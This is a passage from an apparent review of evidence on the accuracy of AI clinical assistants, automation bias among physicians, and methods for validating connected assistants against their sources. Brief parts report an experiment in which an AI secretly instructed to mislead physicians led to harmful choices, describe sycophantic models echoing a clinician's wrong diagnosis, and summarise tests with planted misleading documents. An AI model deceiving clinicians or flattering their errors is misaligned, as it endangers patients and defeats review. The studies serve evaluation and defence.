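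The gap between DailyMed and Medicare coverage may also be due to chance. For example, the percentages would fit 73 answers per source, with one poor answer for DailyMed and five for Medicare coverage. The published scores cover only five of the plugin's nine apps and leave out openFDA, where two agents in the DrugAudit test got false counts.

OpenAI's announcement does not explain how the questions were chosen or what happened between the two rounds. A question that already names the right American drug, dosage form and label version skips the steps where a lookup is most likely to go wrong. If engineers fixed faults after the first round and the scores come from the second, those scores would be higher than scores on new questions.

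It is also unclear whether the physicians opened the source records. If they did not, a fluent summary of the wrong label could have looked accurate to them. OpenAI does not report how often two physicians agreed about the same answer. It also does not describe the reasons for the 39 or so unsafe ratings, which could range from a missing caution to a dangerous overdose.

The most useful missing figure is the same model's score on the same questions with the connectors switched off. Models retain a lot of information about common drugs and well-known trials from training, as Fezzi's test of remembered NCT numbers showed. If ChatGPT scored 97% on the DailyMed questions without the connector, the connector would be adding very little, whereas a score of 70% would mean it prevents most of the errors.

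The raters are also connected to the product. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that the company works with hundreds of physicians, who have reviewed more than 700,000 responses, and that their feedback becomes the criteria its researchers use to measure progress. A model adjusted to one group's criteria will probably score higher with that group than with outsiders.

### OpenAI's other evaluations

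Before OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026, physician advisers tested it on 6,924 conversations in their daily work. They rated 99.6% of responses safe and accurate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool*, which leaves about 28 that did not get that rating. Questions from daily work are more realistic than invented ones, but the advisers may have asked mostly about subjects where they expected the product to do well.

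For each example in a subset of 355, three independent physicians specified the correct citations so that OpenAI could compare them with the assistant's sources. This comparison can detect a well-written answer based on the wrong study, but not an answer that cites the right study and misreports it.

The November 2026 figures concern agents that work inside patient records. Pennic reports a 99% safety rating for GPT-6 Astra across 325 simulated tasks, which physicians designed based on a clinician's inbox. Physicians rated its work "very" or "extremely" helpful in 93% of 646 assessments and less favourably in the other 45 or so.

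Pennic describes the 99% as a share of tasks and also as a share of actions. If it refers to tasks, about three of the 325 were unsafe. If it refers to actions, more tasks could have been affected, because each task involves many actions. With ten actions per task, about 32 actions would be unsafe, and if each occurred in a different task, one task in ten would contain an unsafe action. Neither reading gives an error rate for lookups, because the agents did not have to query a registry or drug database.

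### Figures from other companies

OpenEvidence, an AI search service for clinicians, announced on December 3, 2026 that any American practice could connect it to patient records free of charge. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, notes that the announcement contains no data on accuracy or patient outcomes. The company does report that more than 60% of queries at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, use information from the chart. That figure measures the feature's popularity, and busy clinicians may use it often without checking it.

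In Doximity's comparison of medication doses, which Hughes reported in October, the company's own specialised tool did better than general models. The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which general models such as Claude and Gemini outperformed dedicated medical tools. Both results could be right, because a tool built to verify doses may be better at that task and worse at others. A hospital therefore cannot assume that an assistant sold for medical use is more accurate than a general model.

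### Errors in services open to the public

OpenAI also uses automated monitors to check ChatGPT's health answers in live conversations for possible factual errors. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* reports that the share of answers with at least one flagged error fell by 71% in two months. This is the only one of OpenAI's figures here that comes from live use by the public, but it is a relative change, so it could mean a fall from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%.

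*AI Giants Vie for Healthcare Dollars* reports that Google withdrew AI-written search summaries after people found incorrect health information in them. The physician Céline Gounder asked the US federal government's chatbot 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects. She reports in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that it got some of them wrong.

These cases show that a large company and an official body have given the public faulty health answers. They don't provide an error rate, because people looking for errors choose questions likely to produce them. An investigator would also need the tool log to attribute such an error to a failed lookup.

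### Medication reviews on NHS records

The most informative study on real patients comes from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, on the records of patients in Cheshire and Merseyside. The model had to find medication problems and propose a solution, but nobody acted on its recommendations. It had no access to prescribing guides or other reference sources, so the results are a baseline for measuring how much lookup might help.

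The researchers selected 300 patients from a region with 2.1 million adults. Of these, 100 met at least one standard indicator of risky prescribing, and 100 were similar patients who met none. The other 100 came from the rest of the population, and the model had flagged half of this last group. This selection made problems far more common in the sample than among ordinary patients. The researchers excluded 23 patients for poor data, leaving 277.

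An experienced clinician judged every case. The researchers had first looked at whether past medication reviews could provide the right answers, but the records were unsuitable because doctors were about as likely to change a patient's medication within three months whether the review had recorded a problem (30.8%) or not (30.2%).

The clinician found that 206 of the 277 patients had a problem that required action. The table shows these patients at each step of a review.

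| Step | Patients |
|---|---|
| The model flagged a problem | 206 |
| It identified all the problems correctly | 121 |
| It also proposed the right action | 71 |

Another 71 patients had no problem. The model correctly flagged nothing for 59 of them and raised a false alarm for the other 12. Together with the 71 patients with a problem for whom it was fully right, this makes 130 patients, or 46.9%. Measuring only whether it detected a problem would have given an accuracy of 95.7%.

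### Missing knowledge and misjudged context

Normand and colleagues found 178 failures by the model in 148 patients and sorted them by cause. Only 25 (14%) were errors of fact, and the other 153 were errors of judgement about the patient or the health service.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting with too little information | 51 | Withholding methotrexate because of an interaction, without asking the specialist, which risked a relapse |
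| Applying guidelines without regard to the patient | 49 | Restarting four kinds of heart drug that a frail woman of 80 had stopped nine months earlier |
| Misunderstanding how care works in Britain | 30 | Treating ramipril 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg as a duplicate, although the patient needed both to make 3.75 mg |
| Wrong facts | 25 | Stating that a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, a heart drug, contained the blood thinner clopidogrel |
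| Right goal, unsafe order of steps | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive pill before arranging a replacement |

A connector to an official drug database could have corrected the clopidogrel error, and the researchers suggest automatic lookups for such cases. They also conclude that better retrieval would not fix most of the failures. That seems right, though 14% is probably too low an estimate of the share that lookups could fix. In nine of the context errors, the model missed a specific risk, such as methotrexate without the folic acid that should go with it, and in four it abruptly stopped a drug that patients must taper. Official drug information often covers both points. Adding these 13 cases to the 25 gives 38, or 21% of the failures.

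A model may have the relevant information and still not use it. The researchers explained in their prompt that doctors often prescribe two strengths of a drug to reach a dose that no single tablet provides, yet the model still flagged such pairs as mistakes. A connector that returned the same explanation might have worked no better.

The prompt may also have caused some of the overconfidence. It required specific actions and allowed a referral to a specialist only if the model stated what needed to happen. In the methotrexate case, asking a specialist was the better choice. The model also had to answer in one pass from coded data, with no free-text notes and no way to request more information. An assistant that could search the record and ask questions might avoid some of the 51 failures in the top row.

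The results may overstate the model's accuracy at detecting problems, because the clinician saw its answers before judging each case. To estimate this effect, the researchers ran the model ten times on each patient. It repeated an initial warning 96.4% of the time but an initial "no problem" only 62.9% of the time. From these rates, they calculated that its accuracy at detecting problems should have been about 87.8%, 7.9 points below the observed figure. They attribute the difference to the clinician's tendency to agree with the model's answers.

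The model's advice also varied between repeated runs. Automatic scores for the same patient, on a scale from 0 to 1, typically differed by more than 0.5 between the best and worst of ten runs. A vendor that collects one answer per question cannot detect this variation. The model also did worse with complicated patients. Its average score based on the clinician's judgements was 0.83 for people on at most four medicines and 0.65 for people on 15 or more.

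Newer models would probably do better overall, since gpt-oss-120b clearly outperformed the smaller gpt-oss-20b. General ability mattered more than medical training. The medically trained MedGemma 27B scored 0.239 on the automatic scale, compared with 0.334 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.459 for gpt-oss-120b.

### When a wrong answer counts as safe

A clinician also graded how much harm would result if someone carried out the model's recommendations without review. The grades were no harm in 48.3% of cases, mild harm in 43.5% and moderate harm in 7.5%. One case was potentially severe because the model recommended stopping verapamil immediately, without accounting for the drug's role in controlling the patient's heart rate. Normand and colleagues present these as shares of all the failures, but the percentages match counts of 71, 64, 11 and 1 among the 147 patients whose reviews were not fully correct.

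On that reading, the share of "safe" reviews depends heavily on the definition:

| Definition of an acceptable review | Patients | Share of 277 |
|---|---|---|
| At most mild harm | 265 | 96% |
| No harm | 201 | 73% |
| Fully correct | 130 | 47% |

OpenAI's 99.1% for patient records could hide a similar gap, because the company published neither its definition of "safe" nor the share of answers that were fully correct. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, and many of OpenAI's 27 uses carry less risk than a medication review. But a hospital deciding whether to rely on an assistant's medication advice would need figures for both harm and correctness.

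### Decision support in working clinics

Apart from evaluations of trial-matching tools that hospitals have used with their own patients, the largest evaluations in working clinics are of decision-support systems, in which a model reads what the clinician has entered and warns of possible mistakes. The model does not have to search a registry or drug database, so the results apply only indirectly to connected assistants.

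Korom and colleagues studied such a system in 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi. It ran on GPT-4o, and several of the study's authors worked at OpenAI. Over 39,849 visits, as Normand and colleagues summarise the results, clinicians with access to the system made fewer errors of every kind measured:

| Kind of error | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 10% |
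| Diagnosis | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% |

The researchers found no case where the advice caused harm. Patients' reports of how they felt soon afterwards differed only slightly between the groups, possibly by chance. The study is good evidence that a model can reduce mistakes in the clinic, but much weaker evidence that patients recover better as a result.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a cluster-randomised trial, which randomises groups rather than individual patients. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 encounters, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

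Most of the advice was sound, but the trial found no evidence that it improved prescribing. The odds ratio for correct antibiotic use was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55), where 1 means no difference between the groups. The system could therefore have roughly halved the odds of correct use or raised them by about half. The interval for incorrect malaria prescriptions was even wider, from 0.17 to 3.43. A panel's rating of the advice is therefore no substitute for measuring what clinicians prescribe after reading it.

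## Studies of how people check AI answers, and how errors reach decisions

Companies that sell medical AI assistants, regulators and professional bodies all rely on clinicians to catch faulty answers before anyone acts on them. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, quotes a 2024 policy that makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". The policy comes from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors. Ashoo adds that in a growing number of studies, physicians often fail to recognise the AI's errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and researchers usually measure it by planting errors in the advice.

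### Experiments with planted errors

*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial of this kind that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 physicians. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, all six of the AI's suggestions were sound, and for the other half, three contained serious errors. In one case, a 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited a muscle test result that the physicians had never received.

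Physicians with the flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a score of diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The effect of reading a wrong suggestion is probably larger than this 11.6-point gap, because half of the advice in the flawed group was correct and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, they differed by about 23 points on the other three. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. The course evidently did not fully protect them from wrong advice, but how much it helped is unknown because the study had no untrained group.

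Bihorac also summarises a 2023 study in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than when they worked unaided. Highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used did little to restore their accuracy.

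Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The clearest figures come from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
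|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers wrote the suggestions, so the study measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. Twelve of the 40 suggestions were wrong, presumably a higher error rate than a real product would have.

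Correct AI advice can improve decisions as much as wrong advice worsens them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely. That figure must refer to the odds, because a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. Wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were on their own. The review also reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, which is a concern for drug labels that run to dozens of pages.

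Some of this deference is not specific to AI. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, cited in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a radiologist. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case, deliberately harmful advice, with 225 physicians. They made harmful choices at 49% of targeted decisions when the AI had secret instructions to mislead them, compared with 2% when it had instructions to help.

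All of these experiments used diagnosis or treatment decisions, not lookups in a drug database or registry. A pharmacist can check a label warning more easily than a radiologist can check a diagnosis, because the official text is one click away. But a quoted warning may also seem to need less checking.

### Evidence that review works

People catch many errors when they can compare the output with something else. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who signs such a note normally took part in the visit and can compare the draft with memory. Omissions were still hard to spot, because the reviewer has to think of something that is not on the page. This is a serious weakness because most of the harmful errors in the NOHARM study were omissions.

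Some evidence also suggests that doctors in ordinary practice do not simply copy what an AI gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that helps prepare for a patient's consultation with a specialist. The researchers trained software to distinguish notes by physicians who had PreA's help from notes by those who did not, and it did little better than chance (F1 0.57). They regard this as compelling evidence against direct adoption of the chatbot's content. The result does make wholesale copying unlikely, but the researchers did not plant errors, and a few copied mistakes among hundreds of sound notes would hardly affect the comparison.

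Warnings can make reviewers more alert. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians, all with AI training, worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of how accurate the recommendation was likely to be. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

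The average rating of three other language models set the colour of the light. This could work well for detecting a faulty diagnosis, which a second model can recognise from the facts of the case. It would probably work less well for detecting a faulty lookup, because all three models might read the same outdated label and turn the light green.

### Whether the errors of clinicians and chatbots add up

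Seugling reports on a late-2026 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* which argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's errors add up instead of cancelling out, so a chatbot does not offer the benefit of a second opinion from someone who makes different mistakes. The paper is probably the review by W. Michael Brode that Bihorac discusses. Brode recommends that clinicians form their own assessment before they consult an AI, and asks developers to design their software so that clinicians can do this.

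*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes how a model could reinforce a clinician's error. The clinician mentions a mistaken diagnosis in the question, the model agrees with it, and its confident reply then seems to confirm what the clinician already believed. Suppose a clinician would be wrong in 20 of 100 cases and a model in 10. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in about two cases, and most of their other mistakes would show up as disagreements. If the model repeated half of the clinician's mistakes, the two would agree on a wrong answer in ten cases.

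A trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft offers some evidence that models follow the clinician's lead. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, Bihorac reports, an AI that had seen a physician's three suggested diagnoses included all three in its answer 48% of the time. When the AI answered first, the two lists overlapped completely in only 3% of cases. The overlap makes agreement between physician and AI much weaker evidence that a diagnosis is correct, though it doesn't measure shared errors, since some of the physicians' suggestions were surely right.

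The same trial gives little support to the advice that clinicians should give their own opinion before seeing the AI's. The 70 physicians averaged 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment that Bihorac describes, 48 physicians judged recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable, and recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. It may matter more that clinicians keep their opinion out of the question they ask the AI. A pharmacist who asks "What does the current label warn about?" gives the assistant less to agree with than one who asks it to confirm that a drug is safe.

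In August 2026, Medical Economics reported on a *JAMA* article by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, including Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI. They argue that where AI alone consistently does better than people alone, it also does better than the two together, so human correction is likely to make its performance worse. For example, a reviewer who overrules ten right answers for every five wrong ones adds more errors than they remove.

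*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, not all in medicine. People working with AI did better than people working alone in 85% of the studies. But on average they did slightly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than the better of the person or the AI alone. So when an AI already outperforms a person, having them work together may not improve the results.

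The case for removing the human reviewer depends mainly on whether the AI is better at the task. The model that mapped terms to the OMOP vocabulary made fewer serious errors than the human experts, but fewer than half of gpt-oss-120b's medication reviews were fully correct, so the case is weak for medication review.

### Whether users open the cited source

Citations can protect people from errors in AI answers only if someone reads the sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used data from a panel of web users to measure how often people click on the sources cited in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above some search results. Users clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

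Chatbot users check somewhat more often. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of several chatbots, found that participants checked references most with ChatGPT, where the hover rate was about 22% and the click rate about 12%. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems with less accurate references. Participants often agreed with an answer because it sounded plausible.

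*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI answers came with relevant citations, random citations or none. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. They checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%), and more than half of the participants who saw citations never checked any.

Random citations no longer raised trust when people checked them. Those answers scored 7.55 for trust, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citation. Across all answers, people who checked also reported lower trust, but checking may not have caused this, since people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it. The experiment randomised the citations but not whether the answers were true. Still, if an irrelevant source can increase trust, a real drug label attached to a misquoted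 warning probably can too.

Most of these participants were not clinicians looking up a dose, and a pharmacist has more reason to check an answer than someone curious about a film. But even readers who are willing to check can have difficulty. *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* reports that five physicians who tested the system all found the publications behind its answers, but one could not find the specific passage.

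### From a wrong drug record to a prescription

A wrong drug record can harm a patient when someone copies it into a prescription. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested software that compiles a patient's medication history from video and speech. The software got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong (2.1%), partly because some products look alike or come in similar strengths, such as 145 mg and 160 mg tablets. At that rate, if errors are independent, about one in three histories with 20 data points would contain at least one mistake.

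Suppose the history lists the 160 mg tablet for a patient who takes 145 mg. A doctor who trusts it renews the prescription at 160 mg. The pharmacy's final check compares the medicine in the bottle with the prescription label, according to *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*. The tablets match the label, so they pass and the patient goes home with the wrong strength. A pharmacist who also compares the prescription with the patient's earlier ones could still notice the change.

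Researchers have observed most of this route in practice with older software. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. If both percentages refer to the same set of cases, about two in five of the accepted errors led to treatment. The paper also cites a study in which false alerts in electronic prescribing software increased the total number of prescribing errors.

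### From a misread criterion to a missed trial

An error in a trial search can harm a patient without leaving anything to review. For example, when TrialGPT 2.0 wrongly ruled out a trial because of one patient's earlier chemotherapy, the doctors found the trial only because staff had run their own search.

In a clinic without that second search, the doctor would have received a list of other trials, each with a real NCT number and an accurate summary. Checking every entry would not have revealed that a trial was missing. Similarly, when staff review only the patients that screening software accepts, they don't see the ones it wrongly rejected.

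The trial also loses a participant. If the software misreads the same criterion for everyone, the trial may enroll few patients of a certain kind, such as people who have had cancer before, and its results will be less informative about them.

### From a wrong code list to a claim or a study

On an insurance claim, a nonexistent or expired code often does less damage than a wrong but valid one. If a clinic still bills plantar fasciitis under the old code M72.2, the insurer should reject the claim. The clinic loses time, but it learns of the mistake and can fix it. If an assistant suggests M72.21 instead, the claim may go through, and the patient's record will wrongly show Ledderhose disease. The insurer could also refuse to pay because the treatment does not suit that disease, or demand the money back after an audit.

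In research, a wrong code list can bias the result. Suppose a drug doubles the risk of a liver injury from 1% to 2%. A model compiles the list of codes for the injury and includes one for a harmless condition, which another 4% of patients have whether or not they take the drug. The study then counts "injuries" in 6% of users and 5% of other patients:

6% / 5% = 1.2

A doubled risk now looks like an increase of 20%. Adding more patients would only make the wrong figure more precise. If the list instead leaves out codes and misses half of the real injuries in both groups, the study finds rates of 1% and 0.5%. The ratio is still 2, but the absolute increase in risk appears half as large as it really is.

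### One patient or thousands

Two systems with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm. If an assistant answers 10,000 separate questions about drugs and 1% of the answers are wrong, about 100 patients are at risk, each from a different mistake. Someone reviews each answer, so there are 100 chances to notice a mistake.

If a model maps one hospital code to the wrong OMOP concept in a research database, and 10,000 records contain that code, all 10,000 are wrong. A person may have looked at the mapping only once, in a long table, before the software applied it. At the rate of serious errors that Ahn and colleagues found, a table of a few hundred terms could easily contain dozens of them. An outdated copy of the ICD-10 codes in a connector can likewise repeat a mistake for every clinic that uses the connector.

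Repeated errors are easier to repair, however. Correcting one mapping fixes every affected record, if the researchers kept the original codes, whereas someone has to find each patient to undo 100 separate prescription mistakes. Review time is therefore probably better spent on a code list than on any single answer, particularly before anyone uses the list in a study.

### How errors accumulate, and what a reviewer can catch

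A simple calculation combines the assistant's errors with the reviewer's. Suppose that an assistant identifies the right drug for 98% of questions, then finds the right current label 97% of the time, and then summarises it correctly 95% of the time. These figures are only illustrative. The share of correct answers is:

0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.903

Out of 1,000 answers, about 97 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors stops 58 of them and leaves 39.

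The number of errors that remain depends heavily on the share the reviewer catches, taken here as 60%. If reviewers caught only 45.5%, the share of mammograms that the most experienced radiologists rated correctly despite wrong advice, about 53 errors would remain. If review cut errors by almost 90%, the reduction reported for drafted notes, about 12 would remain.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. This assumption makes little difference between the assistant's own steps. 90% of answers would be right if the three kinds of failure never affected the same question, and 95% would be right if they all affected the same difficult questions. The assumption matters much more between the assistant and the reviewer, because a reviewer who reads only the assistant's summary depends on the assistant for all the evidence.

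The 97 errors consist of about 20 answers about the wrong drug, 29 from the wrong label or an old version, and 48 that misstate the right label. A reviewer who opens the cited label can detect the 48 misstatements by comparing it with the answer, but not the other 49 errors, because those answers agree with the label they cite. A reviewer who reads only the summary can catch only the answers that conflict with what they already know. The table is based on the assumptions that reviewers catch 60% of the errors their method can expose and that those who read only the summary notice one error in ten.

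| What the reviewer does | Errors caught per 1,000 answers | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the lookup from the original question | 58 | 39 |
| Compares the answer with the cited label | 29 | 68 |
| Reads only the summary | 10 | 87 |

The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and an expert on the drug would do better. AI models that judged runs from the agent's final answer alone could not tell faulty runs from correct ones, but they lacked a clinician's knowledge of the patient.

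A second reviewer may add little for the same reason. If two reviewers each caught 60% of errors independently, 16% of errors would escape both, or about 16 per 1,000 answers. But suppose half of the errors are obvious and everyone catches them, while each reviewer catches only 20% of the other half. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall, and the first still misses 39 errors. These are all hard to spot, so the second reviewer catches only about eight of them and 31 remain.

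## Validating a connected assistant against its sources

Reviewers miss many of an assistant's errors, so a hospital or drug company should find out how often the assistant is wrong before staff rely on it, whether or not the law requires this. Validating an assistant means testing whether its answers agree with the authoritative source for a stated use. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and AI developers, acknowledged in its July guide to AI agents that there is no accepted gold standard for evaluating them (CHAI, 2026). But researchers have already tried most of the methods an organisation would need.

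### Defining the use and the worst error

"Answering drug questions" is too broad a task to test. A narrower task is finding the current US label warnings for a product that a pharmacist names, which a tester can check by listing the products and looking up the warnings. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) asks researchers to state who will use a system, what they will enter and how closely a person will supervise it. A hospital can start by stating the same three things about its assistant.

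The team then needs to identify the worst plausible error. For label warnings, this might be replying "no warnings found" for a drug that has a boxed warning. CHAI suggests asking clinicians how they would supervise a staff member doing the same task, and what the software could get wrong that a person almost certainly wouldn't. For example, an assistant that could not open DailyMed might conclude that the drug was safe, which a pharmacist would not do.

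This exercise may show that the task doesn't need an assistant. CHAI's guide cautions that a fixed, validated program suits many workflows better. For example, a search of the official file is enough to check whether a code is in the 2027 release of ICD-10-CM.

The team should grade the errors and set the pass mark before it sees any results, because people are tempted to excuse failures afterwards. Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026) did this in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, which covers software that helps judge whether a drug caused a reported reaction. They required more than 95% agreement with experts on questions with direct evidence, such as the product label, and more than 60% on questions that need more clinical judgement. The second mark is lenient, which shows that a threshold set in advance is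 not necessarily safe. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* warns that published benchmark values are not universal pass marks and advises organisations to set thresholds against their own baseline.

### Building the test set

The best way to write a test question is to start from the source record. The tester saves the record with its identifier, version and retrieval date, then writes a question that the record answers. Wang and colleagues built DrugAudit this way, but a hospital should take the records directly from the official site so that a fault in the connector can't also corrupt the answer key.

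Some cases should target known weaknesses:

| Type of case | Example | Likely cause of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recent change | The code for plantar fasciitis of the right foot on October 1, 2026 | An outdated copy, or an answer from memory |
| Look-alike name | The active ingredient of Tavist ND | Confusion with Tavist |
| Withdrawn product | Whether a patient can start rofecoxib | A missing warning taken as evidence of safety |
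| No answer in the source | ChEMBL's measurements of amiodarone on EGFR | An invented value |

The painkiller rofecoxib was withdrawn worldwide in 2004 because of its heart risks. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses it as an example for an automated checker that searches the web for withdrawn drugs. When the checker finds nothing, it returns "SAFE" with the reason "No withdrawal status found". A search that misses the notice could therefore clear a withdrawn drug. A tester can look for this flaw by asking about a withdrawn drug twice, once normally and once with the source blocked.

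To estimate the error rate in ordinary work, the hospital needs a second set of questions, drawn at random from those staff ask, with patient details removed. It should report the results for the two sets separately.

Paired cases can isolate the effect of one misleading record. For *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026), Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues invented 48 cases to test agents that prepare radiology documents. They made a second version of 43 of the cases, with a plausible mistake in one outside document, such as a transfer letter that placed a collapsed lung on the wrong side. With no safeguards beyond ordinary access permissions and system checks, the agents made a high-severity error in 14.9% of runs on the original cases and 25.0% on the misleading versions. A tester could similarly run a drug question with and without an old label in the search results.

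The answer key needs testing too. Eminovic and colleagues ran two scripted responses through their scoring program for every version of a case, one correct and one with the typical mistake. The program had to pass the first and flag the second, which is an easy way to find a faulty reference answer.

The supplier should not see all the test questions, or it may tune the product to them. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) divides 1,268 invented patients into three groups and keeps the answers for 268 of them private, but developers can still have their results on these patients scored. No source case appears in more than one group, so a system can't do well on the private patients by memorising the public ones.

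### Scoring identifiers, facts, citations and abstention

A single accuracy score can hide a dangerous mistake. For example, a pharmacist might ask about albuterol and get the levalbuterol label's warning about sudden tightening of the airways. The warning is correct because both labels carry it, but the identifier and citation belong to the wrong drug. If the pharmacist then asks about the strength per puff, which differs between the two drugs, the same mix-up could produce a wrong answer.

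**Identifiers.** A program can score identifiers. *PRAXIS* (2026), which tests AI agents for biology, checks whether each identifier exists in the real database and whether the object it names matches the task, then classes it as executable, repairable or unsafe. Only the second check can catch an identifier that exists but names the wrong object.

A program can also compare numbers and codes with the saved record, but a pharmacist should judge paraphrased warnings, without knowing which system wrote them.

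**Citations.** *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026), a paper on plants and animals, tests separately for several ways a citation can fail. Software found the quotation in the source text for 90.1% of 5.5 million rows. A person then checked whether 100 quotations supported the recorded values, and whether 50 values were true. All of them passed, but one person's check of so few rows cannot establish the accuracy of millions.

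An automatic check of a citation's identifier and title can quickly expose an invented or irrelevant article, but it can't detect a relevant one that contradicts the answer. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) used this method on 1,147 PubMed identifiers, searching the articles' titles for 30 terms related to nerve and muscle diseases. Each lookup took less than ten seconds, compared with two to five minutes for a reference that gives only an author and year.

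**Abstention.** Testers should report both the share of unanswerable questions that the assistant declined and the share of answerable ones that it attempted, because a useless assistant that declined everything would score perfectly on the first measure. On questions with no answer, DrugAudit's citation scores give full marks to any reply without a citation, so only the separate correctness score can catch an invented value that cites nothing. Testers should also count "no record exists" and "the search failed" as different answers, since only one of them can be right.

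### Comparing with memory and with people

The same model should answer the same questions with the connector switched off, to show how much the connector adds to what the model learned in training.

More than one trained person should also answer the questions, using the same sources and a realistic time limit. In the test by Park and colleagues, the best of ten models scored 0.73 for reconstructing a patient's list of diagnoses. This was level with the average of seven physicians on a matched subset, but the best physician scored 0.89. A supplier could accurately describe such a model as equal to the average physician, but a hospital that replaced its best reviewer with it would lose accuracy.

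Simple agreement with experts can flatter a system if nearly all the answers are the same. Lopez and colleagues found 96.8% agreement on two of their questions, but kappa was only 0.49 for one and 0.92 for the other. The formula for kappa shows why:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Calculated from the published figures, chance agreement was about 94% on the first question, about the timing of the drug and the reaction, and 59% on the second. The software therefore had little room to do better than chance on the timing question. A label test would have the same weakness if almost every correct answer were "yes, the warning applies".

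The people who score an assistant's answers should not have written the answer key. In the MARCA study, a junior assessor, apparently the same person both times, helped create the reference scores and later turned the software's reasoning into scores. This may have raised the agreement between the two sets of scores. Because the software's scores depended on a person's reading of its reasoning, the study tested a person and the software together, and its results don't show how the software would do alone.

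### Repeating the test

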